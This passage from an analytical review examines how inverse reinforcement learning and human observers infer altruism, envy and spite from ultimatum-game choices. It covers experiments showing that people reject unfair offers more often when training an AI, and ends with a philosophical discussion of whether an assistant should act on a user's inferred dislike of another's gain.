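This is partly because a single round has only twelve possible outcomes, which are too few to determine weights on 33 features. The round ends either in one of eleven splits or with nothing for both players. After any accepted offer, for instance, either the player has at least $60 or the other has at least $50, but never both, so the method can shift weight from one feature to the other without changing any choice.

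The simulated responders accepted or refused offers at fixed rates for each round, regardless of their winnings. The trained player always makes the same choice in the same state, so to imitate someone who accepts some offers of $30 and refuses others, it has to base its replies on something that varies, such as its winnings so far. Any weight on winnings may therefore be an artifact of the method rather than a human motive. The simulated proposers also ignored refusals, so if some of Roth's participants were refusing offers as a bargaining strategy, the method could only record this as something they valued.

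### Two Bayesian methods for inferring altruism

A Bayesian observer keeps a probability for every candidate reward and adjusts it after each choice, based on how well that candidate predicted the choice. A programming tutorial titled *Ultimatum Game*, like Yudkowsky's article, works through an example with an imaginary responder. The responder's weights on money, being behind and being ahead can each range from 0 to 1, and the observer initially estimates each at 0.5. When the responder refuses $3 out of $10, the estimated weight on money falls to 0.40 and the estimated dislike of being behind rises to 0.65. Later the responder also refuses an even split, which leaves no gap to dislike, so the estimated weight on money drops from 0.39 to 0.16. An observer with only these three terms has to attribute every refusal to one of them or to chance, so someone holding out for $6 would appear not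 to care much about money.

Villin and Dimitrakakis apply the same kind of updating to Markov games. They give two methods for separating λ from private rewards using only a finite record of people playing in several groups. Both methods start by assuming that private rewards are probably near zero and that λ is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5.

In the direct method, the observer

1. proposes a private reward function and a λ for every player,
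2. works out the quantal response equilibrium that those rewards would produce in each group,
3. calculates how likely players in that equilibrium would be to make the recorded moves, averaging over plausible values of the precision k, and
4. multiplies the results for all the groups together and by the starting probability of the proposal.

The observer repeats this for many proposals, moving towards those that score well. The second step makes the method slow, because the observer must compute new equilibria for every new proposal.

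The policy-oriented method, which is their main contribution, avoids calculating equilibria. Here the observer

1. estimates from the moves alone how often each player takes each action in each state, and draws several sets of rates that fit the record,
2. proposes private rewards and a λ for every player, as before,
3. measures the gap between each set of rates and sensible play under the proposed rewards, and
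4. scores the proposal by exp(−c × gap), averaged over the sets of rates and multiplied across groups, where c says how strictly the observer expects sensible play.

Villin and Dimitrakakis try two definitions of the gap. One is the most any player could gain by changing their behaviour while the others kept to theirs. The other is the furthest any player's behaviour departs from what the logit choice rule gives for that player, given how the others are acting. The logit gap is much quicker to calculate.

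Villin and Dimitrakakis present the policy-oriented method as assuming nothing about how people choose except that they choose fairly well. That seems too strong, because the method favors rewards that reduce the gap, and the logit gap is zero only for someone who follows the logit rule exactly. If anger made people refuse offers against their own wishes, a reward that treated the refusals as wanted would produce a smaller gap than their true reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

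### Results in random games

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four simulated people, so the observer could see up to four different trios. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one trio or divided among the four. Villin and Dimitrakakis also ran two existing methods, one based on inverse Q-learning and one on adversarial training. They gave both methods the true precision but did not extend them to several groups. The table shows the error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

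| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, logit gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning | not tried | 0.855 |
| Adversarial training | not tried | 3.313 |

Using data from several groups reduced the best method's error in λ by a factor of about fifteen and its error in private rewards by a factor of about seven. The direct method's result with one group is harder to explain, because a single group shouldn't contain enough information to separate λ from private rewards. The method's starting assumptions presumably supplied the missing information. The simulated people had private rewards of zero for most actions and played a quantal response equilibrium, just as the direct method assumes. Real people might not fit these assumptions. In a second set of games, with four players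 drawn from six people, the direct method got worse as the record grew longer.

Bargaining requires finer estimates of λ than these games do. If random guesses and true values both range evenly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 means that the estimate of λ is typically off by about 0.6. The threshold for refusing $2 out of $10 is a λ of −0.25, so an estimate that rough often couldn't separate people who would refuse from people who would accept. A narrower starting range for λ might help, but Villin and Dimitrakakis don't test one.

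### A partner in the kitchen

The second trial used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Two of three simulated chefs work each shift. One chef's private reward comes from delivering meals, another's from cooking them, and the third's from both. Each chef has a λ between −0.25 and 0, so some are willing to get in a colleague's way, for instance by blocking the cooking pot.

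After inferring the private rewards from 1,000 records, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. They chose the partner's λ, from −8 to 8, instead of using the inferred one. The remaining chef worked only for their own reward. If the inference was right, a partner with a high λ should benefit that chef as much as a partner that knew the true rewards would.

The policy-oriented method with the logit gap came very close to this standard across the whole range of λ, despite learning only from mildly spiteful chefs. Its error in the remaining chef's welfare was 0.025, compared with 0.450 for inverse Q-learning and 0.548 for copying the chefs' recorded behaviour. With inverse Q-learning, making the partner kinder didn't help the remaining chef, and in some cases it made that chef worse off. A kind partner acts on its estimate of what the other chef wants, so if that estimate is wrong,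 a higher λ makes it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to inverse Q-learning, which was given data from only one pair of chefs. When the policy-oriented method was also limited to one pair, its welfare error was 0.330, so most of the improvement came from the extra pairs rather than the algorithm.

The kitchen results are also better evidence about private rewards than about altruism. On the scale used above, the method's λ error of 0.008 means it was typically off by roughly 0.3, which is more than the full range of the chefs' true values. Guessing a λ of zero for every chef would have been more accurate. The error did no harm in the kitchen because the researchers discarded the inferred λ and chose another, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a particular chef was spiteful.

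Every player in both trials was a program that followed a quantal response equilibrium with a fixed λ. None retaliated against a teammate who had blocked the pot, or refused to cook until treated better.

### Real players in a repeated game

A search of arXiv for papers posted since June 2025 found no trial of inverse reinforcement learning that fitted a reciprocity term or used real bargaining data. The closest was *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), which analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round of these games, players choose how much to give to a shared fund, and giving helps the group but costs the giver money.

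Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which a player can switch between cooperative and selfish intentions. About 21 percent of players were "switchers", who often reversed course. Earlier studies had left between 18.5 and 32 percent of players in residual categories such as "confused" or "others".

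A method that assumes one fixed reward per person would treat much of the switchers' behaviour as noise. But a model that allows people's aims to change will naturally fit changing behaviour more easily, and the label doesn't explain why people switch. Someone might stop contributing to punish free riders and start again once the others improve, which would reflect one steady wish to reciprocate rather than two intentions.

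### How people judge each other's motives

People often infer motives from choices, so they are a useful comparison. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked students to watch a person choose between two ways of dividing points with another player, and then predict the person's next choice.

In the first experiment, 83 students watched four choosers, each programmed with a different goal. One maximized the two players' combined points, a selfish one maximized its own points, a competitive one maximized its own points minus the other player's, and the fourth tried to lose points. The selfish and competitive choosers acted identically in six of the eight kinds of choice. They differed only when one option gave the chooser 2 more points and the other player 4 more. The selfish chooser took that option and the competitive one rejected it. Students could therefore tell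 these two apart only from their responses to mutually beneficial offers that benefited the other player more.

Stanley and colleagues modelled the students as Bayesian observers who gradually revise their estimates of how much a chooser values each player's points. The model's total prediction error was 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version without learning and 12,058 for one that uses only the latest choice. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models in which students sort choosers into a few fixed types, and the best of these had an error of about 8,470. This is good evidence that the students treated concern for others as a matter of degree.

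Learning this way can be slow. In simulations, observers' estimates of altruism correlated only about 0.30 with the true values after 23 choices. Observers who started very unsure reached correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 by the end, while those who started with firm expectations did no better than chance.

In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting, with payoffs of 1 to 5 points for each player. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 reward formulas. The best had seven parameters: weights on self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, plus three exponents that let each kind of concern grow faster or slower than the number of points.

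They warn that a formula with straight-line terms for both players' payoffs gains nothing from a single term for the gap between them, because the other two weights can absorb it. Their suggested remedies are to bend the terms or to split the gap into envy and guilt. But splitting the gap isn't enough, as a little arithmetic shows. Take two people with these weights and no exponents:

| | Self-interest | Altruism | Envy | Guilt |
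|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Person B | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Person A and Person B both score an outcome as 1.5 × own − 0.5 × other when behind, and as 0.75 × own + 0.25 × other when ahead. They would make the same choice every time, yet Person B has negative altruism, which Stanley and colleagues call sadistic. In their seven-parameter formula, only the exponents can distinguish the two descriptions.

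This makes the most striking result from Stanley and colleagues, the large number of apparently spiteful students, hard to trust. The paper also gives the share of these students as about 27 percent in the introduction but 51 percent in the results. The students received course credit instead of money and knew they might meet the same partners again. The researchers accept that some of the apparent spite may have been punishment for earlier choices, which their formulas leave out.

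A similar problem affects the comparison between what students expected of others and how others behaved. Before seeing any choices, the average predictor seemed to expect envy (0.20) and almost no guilt (−0.04), whereas the average chooser showed almost no envy (0.02) and a fair amount of guilt (0.26). If we ignore the exponents, though, both sets of averages imply nearly the same preferences for someone who is behind, with a weight of about 0.7 on their own points and close to zero on the other player's. The predictors therefore weren't necessarily wrong about how people who are behind would choose, even though the two envy estimates differ.

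### Learning someone else's dislike of inequality

People can infer another person's preferences in the ultimatum game and act on them. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, recruited 200 Americans online for each of two experiments. Participants first responded for themselves to offers of about 10 to 90 percent of the pot. They then responded to 100 offers on behalf of another responder, the "Teacher", and learned after each reply what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again. Half the participants had a Teacher who usually refused only low offers, and the other half had one who usually refused generous offers as well.

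The best of the seven models the researchers compared assumed that participants were inferring the Teacher's envy weight α and guilt weight β in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Each reply sets a limit on one of the weights, which the model uses to update its estimate. For example, refusing $3 out of $10 implies an α above 0.75, and refusing $7 implies a β above 1.75. The other models mostly learned a separate habit for each size of offer.

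These models make different predictions about offers the participant has never seen the Teacher judge. Someone with a β above 1.75 would also refuse $9, since that requires only a β above 1.125. The second experiment therefore gave participants no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants whose Teacher refused moderately generous offers still became more likely to refuse extremely generous ones, both for the Teacher and later for themselves.

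Participants had evidently learned something more general than a list of replies, but not necessarily a pair of weights. A simple rule such as "refuse anything far from half" would carry over to the extreme offers in the same way, and none of the seven models included such a rule. The task was also easier than an outside observer's, because participants knew that the feedback showed the Teacher's preference and did not have to work out whether a refusal was a bargaining policy or a mistake.

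The editors of *eLife*, which published the work, rated the evidence "incomplete". They worried that participants might not have learned to dislike being ahead, and that the two groups might differ because watching a more selfish Teacher reduced people's guilt. A 2024 preprint of the same research, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, partly answers this concern by reporting the changes within each group. In the first experiment, participants whose Teacher refused generous offers became more likely to refuse such offers when choosing for themselves, by 9 percentage points for offers of about 70 percent and 12 points for offers of about 90 percent. The other group's refusals of these offers did not change significantly. But that group came to rate generous offers as fairer, so the editors' concern may well apply to the ratings.

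Refusals of low offers also rose in both groups, by 12 to 18 percentage points. An observer who estimated these participants' envy weights at the start of the session would have underestimated how often they refused low offers at the end, after they had made 100 decisions following someone else's wishes.

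## How people reject when they know an AI is learning from them

Inverse-reward methods usually assume that people choose as they would if nothing were learning from them. In bargaining, that assumption can fail even for someone who cares only about money. If the proposer is a program that adjusts its offers to replies, refusing one offer may lead to a better one later.

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis ran a series of ultimatum games to test whether people respond differently to offers when they believe they are training an AI.

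### Training an AI proposer

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) reported two preregistered online experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from a partner labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as another participant. The researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. Participants received 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round.

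In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their replies would train an AI, which they would face in a second session within a few weeks. The bonus would rise to 15 percent in that session. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer. The 103 people in the control group knew about the second session but were told nothing about training. The second experiment had a control group of 101 and two training groups, one of which was told that only other people would face the trained AI.

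The paper shows acceptance rates only in plots, but its test statistics and group sizes allow a rough estimate of the differences between groups. The last column of the table shows how much lower acceptance of unfair offers was than in the control group, in standard deviations of individual participants' acceptance rates.

| Experiment | People training the AI | Who would face the AI | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers |
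|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | The participant | 0.36 |
| Second | 127 | The participant | 0.62 |
| Second | 107 | Other people only | 0.69 |

If people in these experiments differed from one another as much as Calvillo and Burgeno's students did over $1 offers, the drops would be about 14, 24 and 26 percentage points. All three are unlikely to be due to chance. In the first experiment, training made no clear difference to how often people accepted fair offers. In the second, both training groups accepted fewer of them than the control group, mainly because they turned down more $4 offers.

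Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference, although in several earlier experiments people were more willing to accept low offers from computers. Treiman and colleagues suggest that an anonymous silhouette on a screen may not provoke the anger that a visible human proposer does. So the effect seems to come from the training, not from having an AI as a partner.

If every amount came up equally often, someone who refused all the unfair offers gave up only about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have changed the result, and the experiments provide little evidence of how much people would pay to influence an AI.

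Only the training groups saw the webcam picture, so some people may have refused more because they felt watched. Bolton and Zwick's results with hidden decisions make this plausible. A control group that saw the same picture, with a note that the recording was for research only, would show how much the picture mattered.

### After the training ends

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, and found that people changed their replies to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they stood to benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

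The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their replies this time. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit.

A wish to teach the AI can't directly explain why people refused offers in a session where there was nothing to teach, unless they doubted what they had been told. They may have refused out of habit or to be consistent with their earlier replies, or turning down low offers may have changed their view of what is acceptable. Similar explanations could apply to Zhang and colleagues' participants, who refused more low offers after making 100 decisions for someone else. The difference matters to an observer because a habit might fade, while a changed view of fairness would be a new preference.

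### Teaching, investing or reacting more strongly

Participants who expected to meet the AI again could have refused offers in order to earn more later. Suppose the second session also paid for one round, with the AI making the offer. Refusing every unfair offer in the first session would then pay for itself if it raised the AI's later offer by 33 cents on average, since 15 percent of 33 cents is about 5 cents. A participant could do this without caring about fairness. It is the bargaining policy described earlier, with a proposer that really does learn.

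But people who would never meet the AI refused about as often, which is the best evidence that the motive isn't only money. The comparison could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so self-interest may still contribute a little. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that people may train an AI well for others in the hope that others will do the same for them. They propose testing this with a single session, so that participants can't benefit in a later one.

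*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) gave the AI a different role. In three experiments, some participants learned that they would train an AI to respond to proposals, which either they or other participants would make in a later session. Those who would make the proposals themselves had a financial incentive to accept $2, because they would get the $2 now and might later face an AI that let them keep $8, but participants still rejected unfair offers.

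This is hard to explain as an investment in better offers, unless participants misunderstood the change of roles. Treiman and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. That inference assumes that people who deliberate will pursue money. A person could think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse unfair proposals, including their own. Even Calvillo and Burgeno's most reflective students often refused low offers. Putting some participants under time pressure would test the intuitive account more directly.

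The remaining explanations are that people want to teach the AI fairness and that training the AI strengthens a reaction they already have. *Role Reversals*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, says participants refused offers to teach the AI fairness. However, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool suggests in the WashU release that training may simply have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

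Whether these two accounts make different predictions depends on what gets stronger in the second. If the reminder made people apply their usual standard more reliably, the precision k would rise, and they would accept offers below their break-even point less often and offers above it more often. In the second 2023 experiment, people training an AI became less likely to accept $4, an offer that most responders take. That looks more like a higher standard than the old one applied more reliably. But if training makes unfair offers feel worse, the break-even point also rises, and people make the same choices as they would if they were trying to teach the AI.

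### Who reads the notice

Outside the laboratory, people often learn from a consent notice that an AI will use their data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) examined whether agreeing to such a notice, knowing about the training or reading the details changes how people play.

In the first of two experiments, researchers varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and the two notices changed their behaviour in similar ways.

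The result qualifies Treiman's remark, in the Communications of the ACM article, that "simply introducing the idea of AI" was enough to change behaviour. It is also some evidence against the idea that people refuse merely because they feel watched, since those who opted in knew that an AI would use their data.

People chose whether to read the notice about AI training, though, and those who read it may already have cared more about fairness than those who skipped it. The 2023 experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assigned who was told about the training. They show that the information can change behaviour, but some of the gap between readers and non-readers may still have existed before anyone read the notice.

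A single data set would mix the two groups. If an observer sorted people into types with similar weights, as Bruhin and colleagues did, the readers could look like a more envious type even though some of them differed only in the notice they had seen.

### How teaching can look like envy

The second 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of how large this error could be. In its statistical model, training an AI for oneself lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 1.69, while each additional unit offered raised them by 2.03. If a unit is a dollar and offers are measured from their average, training offsets about 83 cents of an offer (1.69/2.03), ignoring a smaller term for how the effect of training varies with the offer.

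Take a responder who breaks even at $2.80 out of $10, as Calvillo and Burgeno's students did on average. While training an AI, this person would break even at about $3.63. An observer who overlooked the training would use the Fehr–Schmidt threshold and calculate

α = 0.363 / (1 − 2 × 0.363) ≈ 1.32.

That is about twice the 0.64 inferred without the training. The observer would think the person was willing to pay 57 cents to take a dollar from someone who has more, while the untrained replies imply 39 cents. The paper doesn't state how the researchers scaled the offers. Other plausible scalings give a weight from about 0.9 to 2.4, which is too high in every case.

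### Adding the teaching motive to the model

A model can treat what the person expects to achieve by refusing as a separate benefit. For offers of up to half of $10, the advantage of accepting x dollars over refusing becomes

x − 2α(5 − x) − L × T.

Here L is 1 if the person believes that an AI is learning from the reply and 0 otherwise. T is the value of the lesson in dollars, which the model can split further:

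T = own later gain + w × other people's later gain.

The weight w measures how much the person cares about the others who will face the AI. If w were zero, people training an AI only for others would have no reason to refuse more often than the control group. They did refuse more often, so w must be positive if teaching is the explanation.

If L is always 1, however, choices about offers to split $10 can't reveal T, because T is another flat cost of accepting. For every offer up to half, an envy weight of 0.64 with a T of about $1.90 produces the same replies as an envy weight of 1.32 with no T, provided the precision is adjusted. To tell the two apart, the observer needs replies to the same offers with the learning switched off. At the precision that fitted the students, the person with the teaching motive accepts $3 about 34 percent of the time while training an AI and 55 percent of the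 time otherwise. The more envious person accepts it 34 percent of the time in both cases.

That comparison would separate a distributional preference from the effects of training, but it wouldn't show that those effects come from people trying to teach the AI. To test that, experimenters could tell some participants that the AI will face one other person and others that it will face a thousand. Or they could vary whether participants are told that it will learn from every reply or from one in ten. People trying to teach the AI should refuse more often when it will face more people or is more likely to learn from their reply, while people who are just reacting more strongly to unfairness have no reason to.

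How people reject also depends on what they think the AI does with their replies. The 2023 experiments left this open, and Treiman and colleagues point out that participants could have imagined an AI that learned to make fair offers, to maximise its own earnings or even to minimise theirs. They expect people who learn that the AI is maximising its own earnings to become more punitive. Refusing low offers would make sense against such an AI, because it would have to offer more to get a deal, but would achieve nothing against one that merely copied the offers of human proposers. Experimenters would therefore need to explain the learning method, or ask participants what they believed about it.

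The order of the sessions also matters, because the changed behaviour outlasted the training. An observer who switched the learning off afterwards might still see this person accept $3 only 34 percent of the time, and would wrongly attribute the rejections to envy. The observer should measure replies before any training begins, or compare people who have never trained an AI with people who have.

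## Whether an inferred dislike of another's gain should guide a system

An observer may rule out mistakes, bargaining policies and attempts to teach an AI, and correctly infer that a responder dislikes the proposer's gain. Anyone building a system to act on that inference must still decide whether the dislike should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that in 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants machines to learn what people prefer, named antisocial preferences as one of the difficulties of this approach. Economists and philosophers had already argued about the problem for decades, mostly about what a government should do for a whole population. The answer may be different for an assistant that bargains for one person.

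### Counting preferences as people hold them

The simplest approach is to count every preference at the weight the person gives it. Kaplow and Shavell (2003) take this view in *Fairness Versus Welfare* because they think an analyst should not decide what other people ought to value. Their measure of well-being includes people's feelings for others and the satisfaction of knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, so it would presumably also include a wish to punish stingy proposers.

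A system that serves both players by adding up their scores will rarely refuse an offer because of the responder's spite. If the responder puts a weight λ of −0.39 on the proposer's payoff, accepting $2 out of $10 scores 2 − 0.39 × 8, or −1.12, for the responder and 8 for a proposer who cares only about money. The total is 6.88, compared with zero for refusing. The system would refuse only if λ were below −1.25, whereas one that served the responder alone would refuse at any λ below −0.25.

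Large numbers of people can reverse this result. If one person would gain $100 and each onlooker has a λ of −0.05 towards them, every onlooker loses the equivalent of $5, so the system would block the gain once there were more than 20 onlookers. Bernard Williams raised a harsher version, in which a prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no real people hate others intensely enough to outweigh the suffering they would cause. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the hatred needn't be intense if there are enough haters and few enough victims. That seems right, and a system with millions of users could easily meet those conditions.

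Amartya Sen objected to counting malicious preferences even when the utility totals raise no problem. In his example, as Chang describes it, a government either redistributes money from a richer person to a poorer one or lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Even if each person ends up with the same utility in both cases, most of us see a moral difference that the utilities don't capture.

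### Excluding envy and malice

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, would leave a dislike of another's gain out of social welfare. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argues that what is good for a person depends only on their own "true" preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind to choose rationally. This correction would discount the choice of a responder who refused $2 in a rage and later regretted it. It wouldn't remove envy that survives calm reflection, so Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are among a person's true preferences.

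His reason is that our moral obligations to others rest on general goodwill, and even great goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and their other interests still count.

Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, who edited the volume, doubt that Harsanyi can say which preferences are antisocial without relying on a moral judgement. People who enter a contest want something others will have to go without, and Harsanyi presumably wouldn't exclude that wish. If he excluded every preference that refers negatively to other people's preferences, he would have to exclude his own objection to envy. Harsanyi himself says a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward.

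It is unclear whether rejecting an offer expresses an antisocial preference. Harsanyi counts resentment as one, but a responder who resents an unkind offer may see refusing it as a matter of justice. In the Utrecht experiment, participants who valued other people's payoffs refused unfair offers more often than individualistic participants did. A system that discarded refusals as antisocial would therefore overrule the more public-spirited group more often.

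Excluding spite also requires knowing that a refusal came from spite, which the choices may not reveal. Suppose one responder puts a weight of λ = −0.39 on the proposer's gain, and another bears a flat $2.80 cost for accepting any offer. Both would give the same reply to every offer out of $10. A system following Harsanyi's rule would disregard the first responder's spite and accept $2 for them, but it would count the second responder's cost and refuse $2. It would need other evidence to know which responder it was serving.

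Sen and Williams add that it is hard to keep a person's preferences on a consistent scale after removing some of them. The Fehr–Schmidt formula illustrates the problem. Someone who is behind, with an envy weight α of 0.64, scores an outcome as 1.64 × own − 0.64 × other. If the system deletes the term for the other person's money, 1.64 × own remains, so an envious person's dollars count for 64 percent more than anyone else's. If it instead sets α to zero in the original formula, each dollar counts once. Both methods remove the envy, but the person's choices don't show which result is right.

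### Adding up scores that already include other people

Even without malice, a system that serves several people can go wrong by adding up scores that already include their concern for one another. In the two-person formula that Villin and Dimitrakakis use, Ana's score is her private reward plus her λ times Ben's private reward, and Ben's score works the same way. The total is

(1 + Ben's λ) × Ana's private reward + (1 + Ana's λ) × Ben's private reward.

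How much Ana's private reward counts therefore depends on how Ben feels about her. Suppose the system has $6 to give to one of them, and each values a dollar of their own at one unit.

| Ana's λ | Ben's λ | Total if Ana gets $6 | Total if Ben gets $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| −0.39 | 0 | 6 | 3.66 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |

In the second row, Ana loses the money because she is kind towards Ben. The system counts Ben's gain in full for him, then adds half of it for her. In the third row, she gets the money because she is spiteful. If people knew how the system worked, they would have a reason to appear spiteful. When both have a λ of −1, their scores always cancel out, so the system ranks all outcomes equally, including those where neither of them gets anything. When both have a λ below −1, it ranks throwing the $6 away above giving it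 to either of them.

The effect is stronger if people care about each other's overall scores, not just each other's private rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention such "recursive" utility functions as a way to model concern for others. If Ana and Ben each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's overall score, giving Ana $6 results in a score of 8 for her and 4 for Ben. The total is 12, twice the number of dollars given.

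Whether this is a mistake depends on the kind of concern. If Ana feels happier when Ben does well, her happiness is an additional benefit, and Kaplow and Shavell would count it. But people often want others to do well without expecting to feel any better themselves. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that any happiness the parents get from it is secondary. Such a wish is for the child's benefit, so adding it to the total counts that benefit twice.

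Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral views. Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding up utilities applies most naturally to welfare preferences. A system that followed this distinction would add up private rewards and leave out every λ, the weight a person places on another's reward, whether positive or negative. Removing only the negative weights, as Harsanyi proposes, would stop people from gaining from their own spite, but well-liked people would still get more than their share.

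To leave out λ, the system must first separate it from private rewards. Researchers have so far done this only with simulated people. It is easier in an ultimatum game, because the observer can treat each player's monetary payoff as their private reward. With λ left out, the system would accept the $2 offer on behalf of the pair.

### When fairness makes everyone worse off

A designer could give the system a fairness rule to apply whatever the two players want, instead of counting their own wishes about fairness. Kaplow and Shavell argue that any such rule sometimes makes everyone worse off. That violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone is better off under one policy than another, the first is better.

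A simple argument against letting a system act on an inferred dislike of another's gain uses a symmetric case. Suppose two people play many ultimatum games and are proposer and responder equally often. Both care only about money, and every offer is $2 out of $10. If they accept every offer, each earns an average of $5 per game. A system that refused all these offers as unfair would leave both with nothing. Because a symmetric case affects everyone in the same way, a fairness rule that conflicts with welfare in such a case must favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

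Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, give a more general proof. To illustrate the idea, suppose two outcomes, one reached fairly and one unfairly, give each person exactly the same utility. A system that values fairness for its own sake ranks the fair outcome higher. If the unfair outcome also gives each person a small extra sum, such as one cent, everyone prefers it to the fair one. But if the sum is small enough, the system still ranks the fair outcome higher. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), replying to critics under the same title, note that the proof requires a continuity condition, which in this example means that a tiny amount of money can't overturn the system's ranking.

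One reply is that people who care about fairness are not worse off, by their own measure, when they give up money for it. Kaplow and Shavell can accept this, because they count a taste for fairness as part of well-being. If the proposer keeps $8, a responder with an envy weight of 0.64 scores accepting $2 at 2 − 6 × 0.64, or −1.84, and is better off refusing, which scores 0. That refusal therefore doesn't violate the Pareto principle, even if an agent makes it on the responder's behalf, but a system would violate the principle by refusing an offer when both players would rather accept.

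But people's preferences can depend on when the system asks about them. Suppose the two players in the symmetric case both have an envy weight of 0.64 and the average guilt weight of 0.331. An accepted $2 offer scores −1.84 for the responder and 8 − 6 × 0.331, or about 6.01, for the proposer. Over many games, each player averages about 2.09 if they always accept and zero if they always refuse. Both would therefore agree beforehand to accept $2 offers, even though each would refuse one when it arrived. A system that honoured every refusal would make both worse off by their own measure, which includes envy.

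That calculation assumes that proposers keep offering $2. If a known rule of refusing led them to offer $5, each player would average $5, and both would prefer the rule. Harsanyi's essay makes a similar point about promises. Breaking one promise may do more good than harm, but if everyone knew that people could break promises whenever it was slightly beneficial, promises would be much less useful. Similarly, accepting one $2 offer adds $10 to the players' total, but a rule of accepting them all would encourage proposers to make more of them. A system could therefore have a reason to refuse even if it ignored envy altogether.

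Chang proposes instead that the Pareto principle override fairness whenever the two conflict. The system would apply its fairness rule only when people's preferences differ. It would accept $2 if both players wanted to, but could side with a responder who objected. This rule is not continuous, because one extra cent for everyone can reverse its ranking. Chang concedes that such theories violate conditions economists sometimes impose, but thinks those conditions rule out too many plausible moral theories. For bargaining, the sudden reversal seems a minor drawback. A more serious one is that the system would have to know whether the responder really objected, which a refusal doesn't establish.

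### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a system should simply satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's. Preferences change over time, depend on context and come partly from social norms, some of them oppressive, so it is often unclear which preferences a system should serve. They propose instead that a system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help set them. They note that developers who train language models on human judgements already do something like this, since they usually ask judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

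A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, still learning what its user wants but also respecting other people's values. It might try to dissuade an angry user who wished to harm someone, and it might refuse if asked to harm someone directly.

This approach can distinguish between acts that follow from the same weight. Someone with a λ of −0.39 would give up $2 to stop a proposer from getting $8, and would also pay $1 to destroy a stranger's $4. An assistant could reasonably help with the first and decline the second, because the proposer has no claim to the $8 until the responder agrees, while the stranger already owns the $4. A rule that either counted or excluded all spite would treat both requests the same way.

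Someone still has to choose the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list and that society will have to decide collectively. Proposers and responders might well disagree about whether turning down a profitable deal harms the other side. A standard written mainly by proposers could require assistants to accept nearly any offer.

### Three ways to answer a $2 offer

Suppose an agent bargains for a person and receives an offer of $2 out of $10. Its records show that the person has always refused such offers. The agent could refuse as the person would, accept for the money, or follow a norm the person endorses, in this case "refuse less than $3 if the proposer was free to offer more".

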